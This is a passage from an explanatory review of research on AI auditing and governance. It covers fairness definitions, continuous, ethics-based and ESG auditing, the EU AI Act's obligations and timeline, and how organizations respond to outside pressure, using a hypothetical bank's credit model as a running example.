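Laine and colleagues searched four databases for journal articles and conference papers published before March 2022 and found 3,331 results. Screening reduced these to 110, and their reference lists added another 30. The researchers then kept the 93 studies that discussed at length at least one principle or requirement from the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI. They sorted the contents by the eleven principles that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had found in AI guidelines, to avoid using the same list to both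 select and analyze the studies.

Justice and fairness appeared in 84 of the 93 studies, transparency in 53, avoidance of harm in 42 and responsibility in 38. (The article's summary table differs by one on each of these four counts.) Privacy appeared in 25, trust in 22, beneficence (doing good) in 20, and freedom and autonomy in 13. No study discussed sustainability, dignity or solidarity.

People use the word "fairness" to mean different things. One researcher quoted in the review counted at least 21 mathematical definitions. The most common division is between group fairness, which compares outcomes across groups, and individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. Even measures of group fairness can conflict with one another.

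Suppose that 100 people from each of two language groups apply for a loan, and that 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay it. A perfectly accurate system approves exactly those people. It passes a test that compares error rates, because it makes no errors in either group, but fails a test of statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates. If the bank instead approves 70 people from each group to achieve parity, it must refuse at least ten people in the first group who would repay and lend to at least ten in the second who would not. An auditor therefore cannot test the system for fairness until someone has decided which kind of fairness the bank should provide.

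The other principles are no easier to define. Transparency can refer to an algorithm's structure, use or data. Some researchers say that accountability requires someone who is responsible, must give reasons and can face sanctions. Laine and colleagues found no clear definition of avoiding harm, and they describe beneficence as a general goal of auditing rather than something to audit directly. Privacy can hinder the audit itself. The bank's auditors need to know applicants' native language to detect language discrimination, but privacy rules may restrict collecting this data.

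Laine and colleagues grouped 31 interpretations of fairness, bias, transparency and accountability by whether they were social or technical and whether they concerned process or outcome. Fourteen dealt with social aspects of the process, such as how a system represents different groups. Only two dealt with technical outcomes, such as statistical parity and error rates. Technical outcomes are the easiest for a program to check every night, so a continuous audit would probably leave out most of what researchers mean by these principles.

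### Whom the auditing research serves

Some of the 93 studies addressed several groups. Laine and colleagues identified six:

- **System developers and deployers (31 studies)** receive tools, procedures and codes of ethics for finding and avoiding harm.
- **The wider public (30)** is mostly an indirect beneficiary, through fairer treatment and a better understanding of the systems that affect people.
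- **Researchers (25)** get methods and concepts for further work.
- **Auditors (23)** get frameworks for their practice and studies of particular kinds of system, such as facial recognition.
- **Users of AI systems (17)** get tools for examining systems themselves and noticing bias.
- **Regulators (16)** get analyses of how law, principles and actual systems fit together.

Managers are missing from the list, which surprised Laine and colleagues, since managers should want to know whether their systems meet requirements. The auditing literature hardly addresses managers, which is an awkward gap for organizational AI governance because management sets the values and the risk tolerance in the hourglass model. The literature also neglects investors.

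Laine and colleagues also criticize the literature for concentrating on problems that engineers can solve. Researchers can express bias as a formula and reduce it with software, which helps explain why they study it so often. They have paid much less attention to job losses, autonomous warfare or people's role in increasingly automated work. This preference for measurable problems therefore affects ethics-based auditing too, even when people carry out the audit.

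### What generative AI adds

The review's search ended several months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Auditors mostly had in mind systems that made decisions or predictions, such as credit scores. In *Understanding the Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki examined 27 articles that listed ethical principles or issues for AI that produces text, images and other content.

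Laine and colleagues found that the established principles still apply but that their relative importance has changed. Privacy and avoidance of harm receive more attention than before, and transparency receives less. Sustainability, absent from all 93 auditing studies, now appears because training and running large models take so much energy. They also propose six new principles: respect for intellectual property, truthfulness, robustness, recognition of malicious uses, sociocultural responsibility and human-centric design. They call these principles new because the issues are more prominent with generative AI, not because nobody had raised them before.

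Truthfulness, which appears under various names in 17 of the 27 articles, changes an auditor's work most. When the bank audits its credit model, it can compare approvals and refusals. If it also runs a chatbot that answers questions about mortgages, the auditors have to check whether the chatbot invents fees, even though customers can ask it almost anything. The auditors could ask it several hundred typical questions and compare the answers with the bank's price list. That would catch invented fees but not bad advice about whether to borrow.

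Some of the new principles are less useful for audits. Recognition of malicious uses overlaps with avoidance of harm, as Laine and colleagues acknowledge. Human-centric design combines prompt writing, overreliance, emotional intelligence and lack of originality, so an auditor would need a much narrower definition to check a system against it.

The 2025 paper also proposes three "meta-principles" for handling so many demands at once. Organizations should separate fundamental principles from supporting ones, map the contradictions between pairs of principles, and continuously monitor the fundamental ones. The last combines ethics-based and continuous auditing. The condition from 2022 applies here too, because the bank cannot continuously monitor truthfulness until it has decided what counts as a false answer and how many it will tolerate.

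### Investors as outside auditors

Investors cannot test a bank's credit model, but they can ask how the bank governs it and sell their shares if they dislike the answer. Many already assess a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) record alongside its finances. Minkkinen, Niukkanen and Mäntymäki (2022) asked in *What about investors?* whether ESG analysis could also serve as an ethics-based audit of AI.

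ESG analysis has some advantages as a way to audit AI. It examines a whole company, whereas AI audits often look at one system at a time. It can also go beyond the law, which sets only minimum requirements. But ESG investors, as Minkkinen and his co-authors use the term, mainly want to reduce risk and protect their returns. They concentrate on "material" issues, those likely to affect the company's financial performance. Harm to people who have little influence and attract no publicity may never become material.

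Minkkinen and colleagues interviewed five senior Finnish professionals for 34 to 52 minutes each. Three worked in responsible investment, at a bank, a pension insurer and an asset manager, and two were chief executives of companies that make AI products. The researchers present the study as exploratory. It can raise questions about investor practice, but five interviews are too few to show how common any practice is.

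All five said that responsible AI was not yet an everyday topic for investors. ESG evaluations did not usually include AI risks, and one of the investment professionals knew of no standard for assessing them. Investors tended to ask questions after something had gone wrong in public, when people may already have been harmed. They then wondered whether a company they owned had the same problem.

The interviewees discussed what investors should ask, starting with which effects of AI were material to the company. A media company might expose users to privacy violations or filter bubbles, while an industrial company might have neither problem in its core business. Published AI principles counted as a good sign, though their absence was not a major factor in investment decisions. One AI executive warned against crediting a company for published principles without asking how it carries them out.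 The other worried that the market might punish a company for being "too ethical".

The interviewees disagreed about whether existing ESG ratings could cover AI. Some thought indicators such as whistleblowing procedures would transfer easily, while others saw a poor fit or felt they knew too little to judge. Agreeing on the indicators would not guarantee consistent ratings. Agencies already rate the same company differently because they differ in what they include, how they measure it and how they weight it.

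Investors also depend on what companies tell them. A shareholder in the hypothetical bank could read its principles and its sustainability report but would not see the seven-point difference in approval rates. The company may not know everything either, particularly if it bought the system from a supplier. Minkkinen and colleagues found no tools for tracing the effects of AI through supply chains and few usable measures for whole organizations. Investors would see more if the bank audited the system itself and published the results.

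Some investors have since done much more than wait for a scandal. *Integrating ESG and AI* describes an assessment framework that ESG investors and AI researchers developed together. They interviewed 28 companies in eight sectors about their use of AI, and their work gives investors some of the questions that the Finnish interviewees lacked. However, the researchers chose companies partly for their willingness to share information, and an investor would learn much less from a secretive company. The framework's existence also does not show that analysts routinely use it.

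### How the approaches fit together

| | Continuous auditing | Ethics-based auditing | ESG analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | Software that reports to auditors, mostly internal ones | Internal or external auditors | Investors and rating agencies |
| What they examine | An AI system in use | An algorithm, an AI system or an organization | A company |
| How often | In real time or nearly so | No fixed interval | When investors assess a company, often after a controversy |
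| Against which standard | Norms and standards that a program can test | Ethical principles or norms | Issues likely to affect financial performance |

An organization can combine the three approaches. "Continuous" describes how often an audit happens, "ethics-based" describes the standard it applies, and ESG analysis differs mainly in who carries it out. The bank could test one part of fairness every night, ask outside auditors once a year whether its idea of fairness is defensible, and publish both results for investors. The yearly audit matters most for what the nightly program cannot measure.

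In *Keeping AI in Check*, Brackmann presents SCARPI, a process model for continuous ethical auditing that combines two of the approaches. He built it from a systematic literature review because he found that COBIT and ISO 19011, an international standard for auditing management systems, lacked procedures for continuously auditing AI systems throughout their development. Researchers were still designing the basic steps of continuous auditing years after the Turku researchers called for more work on it.

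AI auditors no longer obviously lack software. Birhane and Raji (2024) and their co-authors interviewed 35 people who audit AI and catalogued 390 tools, about ten times as many as the Turku team had assessed, although the two searches had different aims. Many of the tools help auditors set standards or evaluate systems, but they often do too little to help them hold anyone accountable. In the bank's case, an evaluation tool could find the seven-point difference. The auditors would still need someone with the authority to make the bank correct the model, and applicants would need a way to have their refusals reconsidered.

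## How law and other outside pressures reach organizations

The EU AI Act lets public authorities make a company correct or withdraw a high-risk AI system that breaks the rules. It is the most detailed of the outside requirements in the top layer of the hourglass.

### What the Act requires, and when

The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. Limited-risk systems are mainly subject to transparency duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI systems, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest level, for which the Act has few or no specific rules.

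The hypothetical bank's credit-scoring system is therefore high-risk. The bank's duties depend on its role. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer.

The provider of a high-risk system has to:

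- manage its risks throughout its life
- control the quality of the data used for training and testing
- write technical documentation, and instructions for deployers
- build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure
- run a quality management system
- assess whether it conforms to the Act before release, then monitor it and report serious incidents

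A deployer must follow the instructions, keep the logs, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. Public bodies and some companies, including banks that score credit, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, postponed them. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the amendments entered into force. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to ensure that companies had the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements started.

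The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency, and enforcement of the rules already in effect |
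| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, and the end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The ninth ban covers AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect this month. The grace period covered only systems already on the market before August 2026. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that it did not cover the other transparency duties, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives lifts and toys as examples of products subject to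 the 2028 deadline.

So the bank has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules. In the meantime, it is still subject to data protection and non-discrimination law, under which the Finnish tribunal banned a credit-scoring method in 2018.

### The AIGA tasks compared with the final Act

Mäntymäki and colleagues checked each element of their framework against the April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. Legislators then rewrote much of the text, so a framework that matches the proposal may not match the final law.

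The AIGA framework's task on data quality (T34) is closer to the wording of the final AI Act than to the 2021 proposal the researchers were using. The proposal required training, validation and testing data to be "free of errors and complete", which hardly any real data set is. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible" and also requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. T34 calls for data that is adequate in quality and sufficiently relevant, complete and representative.

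The AIGA framework matches the Act less closely on risk management. Under the Act, a provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for any that remain, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The AIGA plan for reducing impacts (T44) follows almost the same order: eliminate, reduce, mitigate, manage. But the Act makes no allowance for the organization's own risk tolerance, and an authority can dispute the provider's judgment. The hypothetical payday lender could therefore complete T44 and still break the law. The framework's early assessment of harms (T40) goes further than the Act by including the distribution of wealth and power, while the Act's risk management concentrates on health, safety and fundamental rights.

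The 2021 proposal did not require deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. The Turku researchers included such a review (T42) because they expected these effects to be among the "centerpieces of future regulatory instruments", and the final Act did add the duty. The bank will have to describe how long and how often it will use its scoring system, whom the system will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then notify the supervisory authority of the results. T42 includes a documented review with legal advice but doesn't mention notifying anyone, so a bank that relied on it would have done much of the assessment but missed the notification.

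The framework also gives each system a single owner, but the Act may divide the duties for that system between two companies. If the bank bought its credit model, the owner would need one list of what the bank must do and another of what the vendor should already have done.

The largest addition to the Act since the 2021 proposal is a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers must document these models, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. None of the eight AIGA components deals specifically with general-purpose models. The new rules mostly help a bank that only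 uses such a model. Under the framework, organizations that cannot inspect an algorithm should review whatever documents they have (T27), and the Act requires the developer to produce more of them.

### When the law is open to interpretation

Comparing tasks with articles assumes that people know what the articles mean. In *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law*, Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues (2025) use the AI Act to argue that compliance is seldom that simple. Legal scholars call the vagueness that appears when someone applies a rule to a new or unusual case "open texture". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classic example was a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly bans cars, but people can reasonably disagree about bicycles or a child's toy car.

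The bank would have the same difficulty with "sufficiently representative" data. Its data could represent its present customers, everyone who applies for a loan, or every adult in the country. Each reading leads to a different data set and perhaps a different model. The bank must choose one reading before it can design a check. Lanamäki and colleagues discuss how organizations reach this kind of "closure" while the law remains uncertain.

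This is a serious objection to using a list of 67 tasks as proof of compliance, because an organization could complete every task while relying on a wrong reading. Viljanen, one of those who raised it, belongs to the Turku group and co-wrote the hourglass model.

The framework partly answers the objection by involving lawyers early and repeatedly. At the planning stage, the organization looks for relevant law (T60), analyzes the legal risks and limits on the design (T61) and reviews the design (T62). It assesses compliance before release (T65) and keeps checking it afterwards (T66 and T67). Lawyers also help with the reviews of fundamental rights and discrimination, and sometimes with the assessment of an algorithm's risks (T41). The task on discrimination (T43) even describes an open-textured rule. Under Finnish law, different treatment can be lawful if its aim is acceptable and the means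 are proportionate, and a checklist can't establish whether those conditions are met.

The framework gives people several occasions to interpret the law, and to revise their reading when a court or regulator disagrees. It helps much less with choosing between two defensible readings. If the bank's lawyers described three meanings of "representative", the AI System Owner might pick the cheapest. The bank could guard against this by recording which reading it chose, why it rejected the others and what would make it reconsider.

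Official guidance will settle some of these questions. FPF lists forthcoming Commission guidelines on risk management and quality management, and the new standards should help companies turn legal terms into procedures. Until then, a company that prepares early has to guess more than one that waits, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to wait.

### Why organizations act

For his master's thesis, *Implementing Ethical AI*, Seppälä (2021) interviewed 13 experts from 12 organizations that developed or used AI. Mäntymäki and Birkstedt supervised the thesis. Seppälä asked the experts how they put ethical principles into practice and what made them do it, then grouped their statements into progressively broader themes, an approach known as the Gioia method.

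The organizations' reasons fell into three groups: trust and risks, pressure from regulators and stakeholders, and business benefits. Ethics played a part, but practical reasons such as complying with rules and keeping customers' trust motivated the organizations more. Interviewees usually have an incentive to make their employer look principled, so their emphasis on practical reasons is fairly credible. However, thirteen interviews can't show how common each motive is.

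Seppälä finished the thesis in March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the regulatory pressure his interviewees described came from existing law, such as data protection, and from rules they expected. Organizations may respond to a law well before it exists, so some may also relax when legislators postpone one.

The published version, *From Ethical AI Principles to Governed AI* (Seppälä, Birkstedt and Mäntymäki, 2021), concentrates on what the organizations did. Their practices fell into four sets: governance, AI design and development, training and knowledge, and communication with stakeholders. In the thesis, Seppälä found these practices fairly similar to what published guidelines recommended. That is encouraging, though experts who agree to be interviewed about ethical AI probably work for organizations that are interested in it.

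Outside pressure may also affect how individual employees use AI. *AI Governance as a Mediator Between Institutional Pressures and Workplace Use* (Pervez, Minkkinen and colleagues, including Mäntymäki, 2025) applies institutional theory, which explains why organizations in the same surroundings come to behave alike. The theory distinguishes three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from sources such as law, normative pressure comes from professional standards, and mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when they are unsure what to do. In the paper's model, all three influence how professionals use generative AI, partly through the organization's governance, which covers transparency, ethical safeguards and monitoring of use.

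A mediator passes on an effect. Suppose a new law leads the bank to forbid staff from pasting customers' data into a chatbot, and staff then use the chatbot less. Here the ban is the mediator. In a simple linear model, if one unit of pressure raises governance by *a* and one unit of governance changes use by *b*, the mediated effect is *a* × *b*. The law may also have a direct effect, for example if employees read about it and become careful on their own.

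Pervez and colleagues propose this model but don't test it. The role they give governance is also ambiguous. They call it a mediator, but they expect it to strengthen or weaken the effects of pressure, which statisticians call moderation. Moderation requires a different test, which checks whether the same pressure has a different effect in companies with strong and weak governance.

A Canadian study suggests that researchers should measure each pressure separately. Madan and Ashok (2024), in *Making Sense of AI Benefits*, surveyed 272 people in public administration and interviewed 38. Of the institutional pressures they measured, only what they call "service coercive pressures" had a significant effect on how beneficial people thought AI was. Pressure from consultants contributed to all the institutional pressures. The study measured opinions about AI's benefits, not use, so it doesn't confirm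 or refute the Turku model, but it does suggest that outside pressures can reach an organization through the consultants it hires.

Outside pressure also varies by sector. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) found through interviews that regulated industries largely get their governance from outside, while companies without a regulator have to create their own. One bank required human involvement in every AI system. A company selling services to other businesses was still writing its policies after almost everyone had started using the tools, and its interviewee described the situation as "Wild West externally, internal policies emerging".

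Practical motives can produce good governance, because a discriminatory model is also a legal risk, but they can also produce governance for show. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* proposes, rather than demonstrates, a link between governance for show and growing regulatory pressure. It draws on Meyer and Rowan's 1977 theory that organizations adopt formal structures to look legitimate without tying them to the actual work. A simple check in any one company is whether its AI ethics committee has ever stopped or changed a system.

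### How ready companies are

The Turku group has studied motives and practices more than readiness for the AI Act. None of the recent publications on Mäntymäki's University of Turku profile mentions such readiness in its title. The DYNAMO study concerned plans for compliance in a single research project.

In a Swedish study, *AI Act high-risk AI compliance challenge and industry impact*, Wagner, Song and colleagues (2025) ranked the AI Act's high-risk requirements by how difficult respondents expected them to be. Three of the 16 respondents were independent experts, and the rest came from six companies. Four factors affected the expected difficulty: the values of the industry and brand, existing regulation, experience with AI, and company size.

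The hypothetical bank might be expected to cope better than an unregulated recruitment start-up because it is already regulated and has compliance staff and procedures for documenting decisions. Respondents were very positive about codes of conduct under which companies voluntarily apply the high-risk rules to other systems. However, Wagner and colleagues measured perceptions, and a company may think a requirement is easy to meet because it has misunderstood it.

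Even regulated companies may not be ready for the EU AI Act. IFSC News' *Only One Third of Financial Firms Fully Prepared for EU AI Act* (2026) reports a survey of about 150 compliance professionals, most of them in Irish finance. Only about a third of firms counted as fully prepared. The survey was done before the Omnibus, when the high-risk deadline still seemed months away. It relied on respondents' own assessments, and "fully prepared" is hard to judge while guidelines and standards are missing.

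### Expectation work

Organizations also try to influence what others expect of them. Minkkinen, Zimmer and Mäntymäki studied how in *Co-Shaping an Ecosystem for Responsible AI* (2023), using EU documents and interviews with people working on responsible AI.

They start with the technological frame, meaning the assumptions, expectations and knowledge through which a group understands a technology and decides what to do with it. They identified four expectations in the documents that made up the EU's frame for a European network of companies, regulators and others working on responsible AI. They then used the interviews to examine how people responded. They call this expectation work, that is, what people deliberately do to create and negotiate expectations about a technology.

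They found five types. The examples here are hypothetical and use one common European hope, that trustworthy AI will help companies compete:

- Reproducing means passing on the expectation much as it stands. A consultant tells clients that trustworthy AI will win them customers.
- Translating means adapting it to one's own setting. A bank decides that "trustworthy" means its staff can explain every refused loan.
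- Extending means adding to it. An auditor argues that companies will also compete on the quality of their AI audits.
- Scrutinizing means questioning it. A researcher asks for evidence that customers choose a bank for its responsible AI.
- Rooting means bringing it down to practical conditions. A small software company explains that it can't afford the documentation its customers would need.

Minkkinen, Zimmer and Mäntymäki class the first three as congruent with the EU's frame and the last two as incongruent. Incongruent work need not be hostile. Cooperation on AI governance needs some people who object, because a regulator who hears only from companies that repeat official hopes will learn little about which rules are unworkable. The risk is that those with the most staff do most of the objecting, since a large bank can send a lawyer to every consultation and a person it refused a loan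 will probably never hear of one.

Governments also interpret the rules before companies receive them. *Regulatory Intermediaries and Chains* (2026) is a case study of the working group that prepared Finland's national law for the AI Act. The group had to work out what the Act required Finnish law to say about designating supervisory authorities. The study describes member states as intermediaries in a "regulatory chain". Several other organizations have thus already shaped the requirements at the top of the hourglass before they reach a Finnish company, and one organization can pass its misunderstanding on to the next.

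The AIGA project's final plans also address relations between organizations. *Roadmap to competitive and socially responsible artificial intelligence* (Minkkinen, 2023), written with the project's partners, lists responsible AI networks and stakeholder pressure among six forces driving the field. The others are the move from principles to governance, the commercial potential of responsible AI, standards, and automation. The roadmap sets five research priorities: governance mechanisms for complex AI systems, links with corporate sustainability, automated governance, the future of responsible AI networks, and the combined social and technical work of putting responsible AI into practice.
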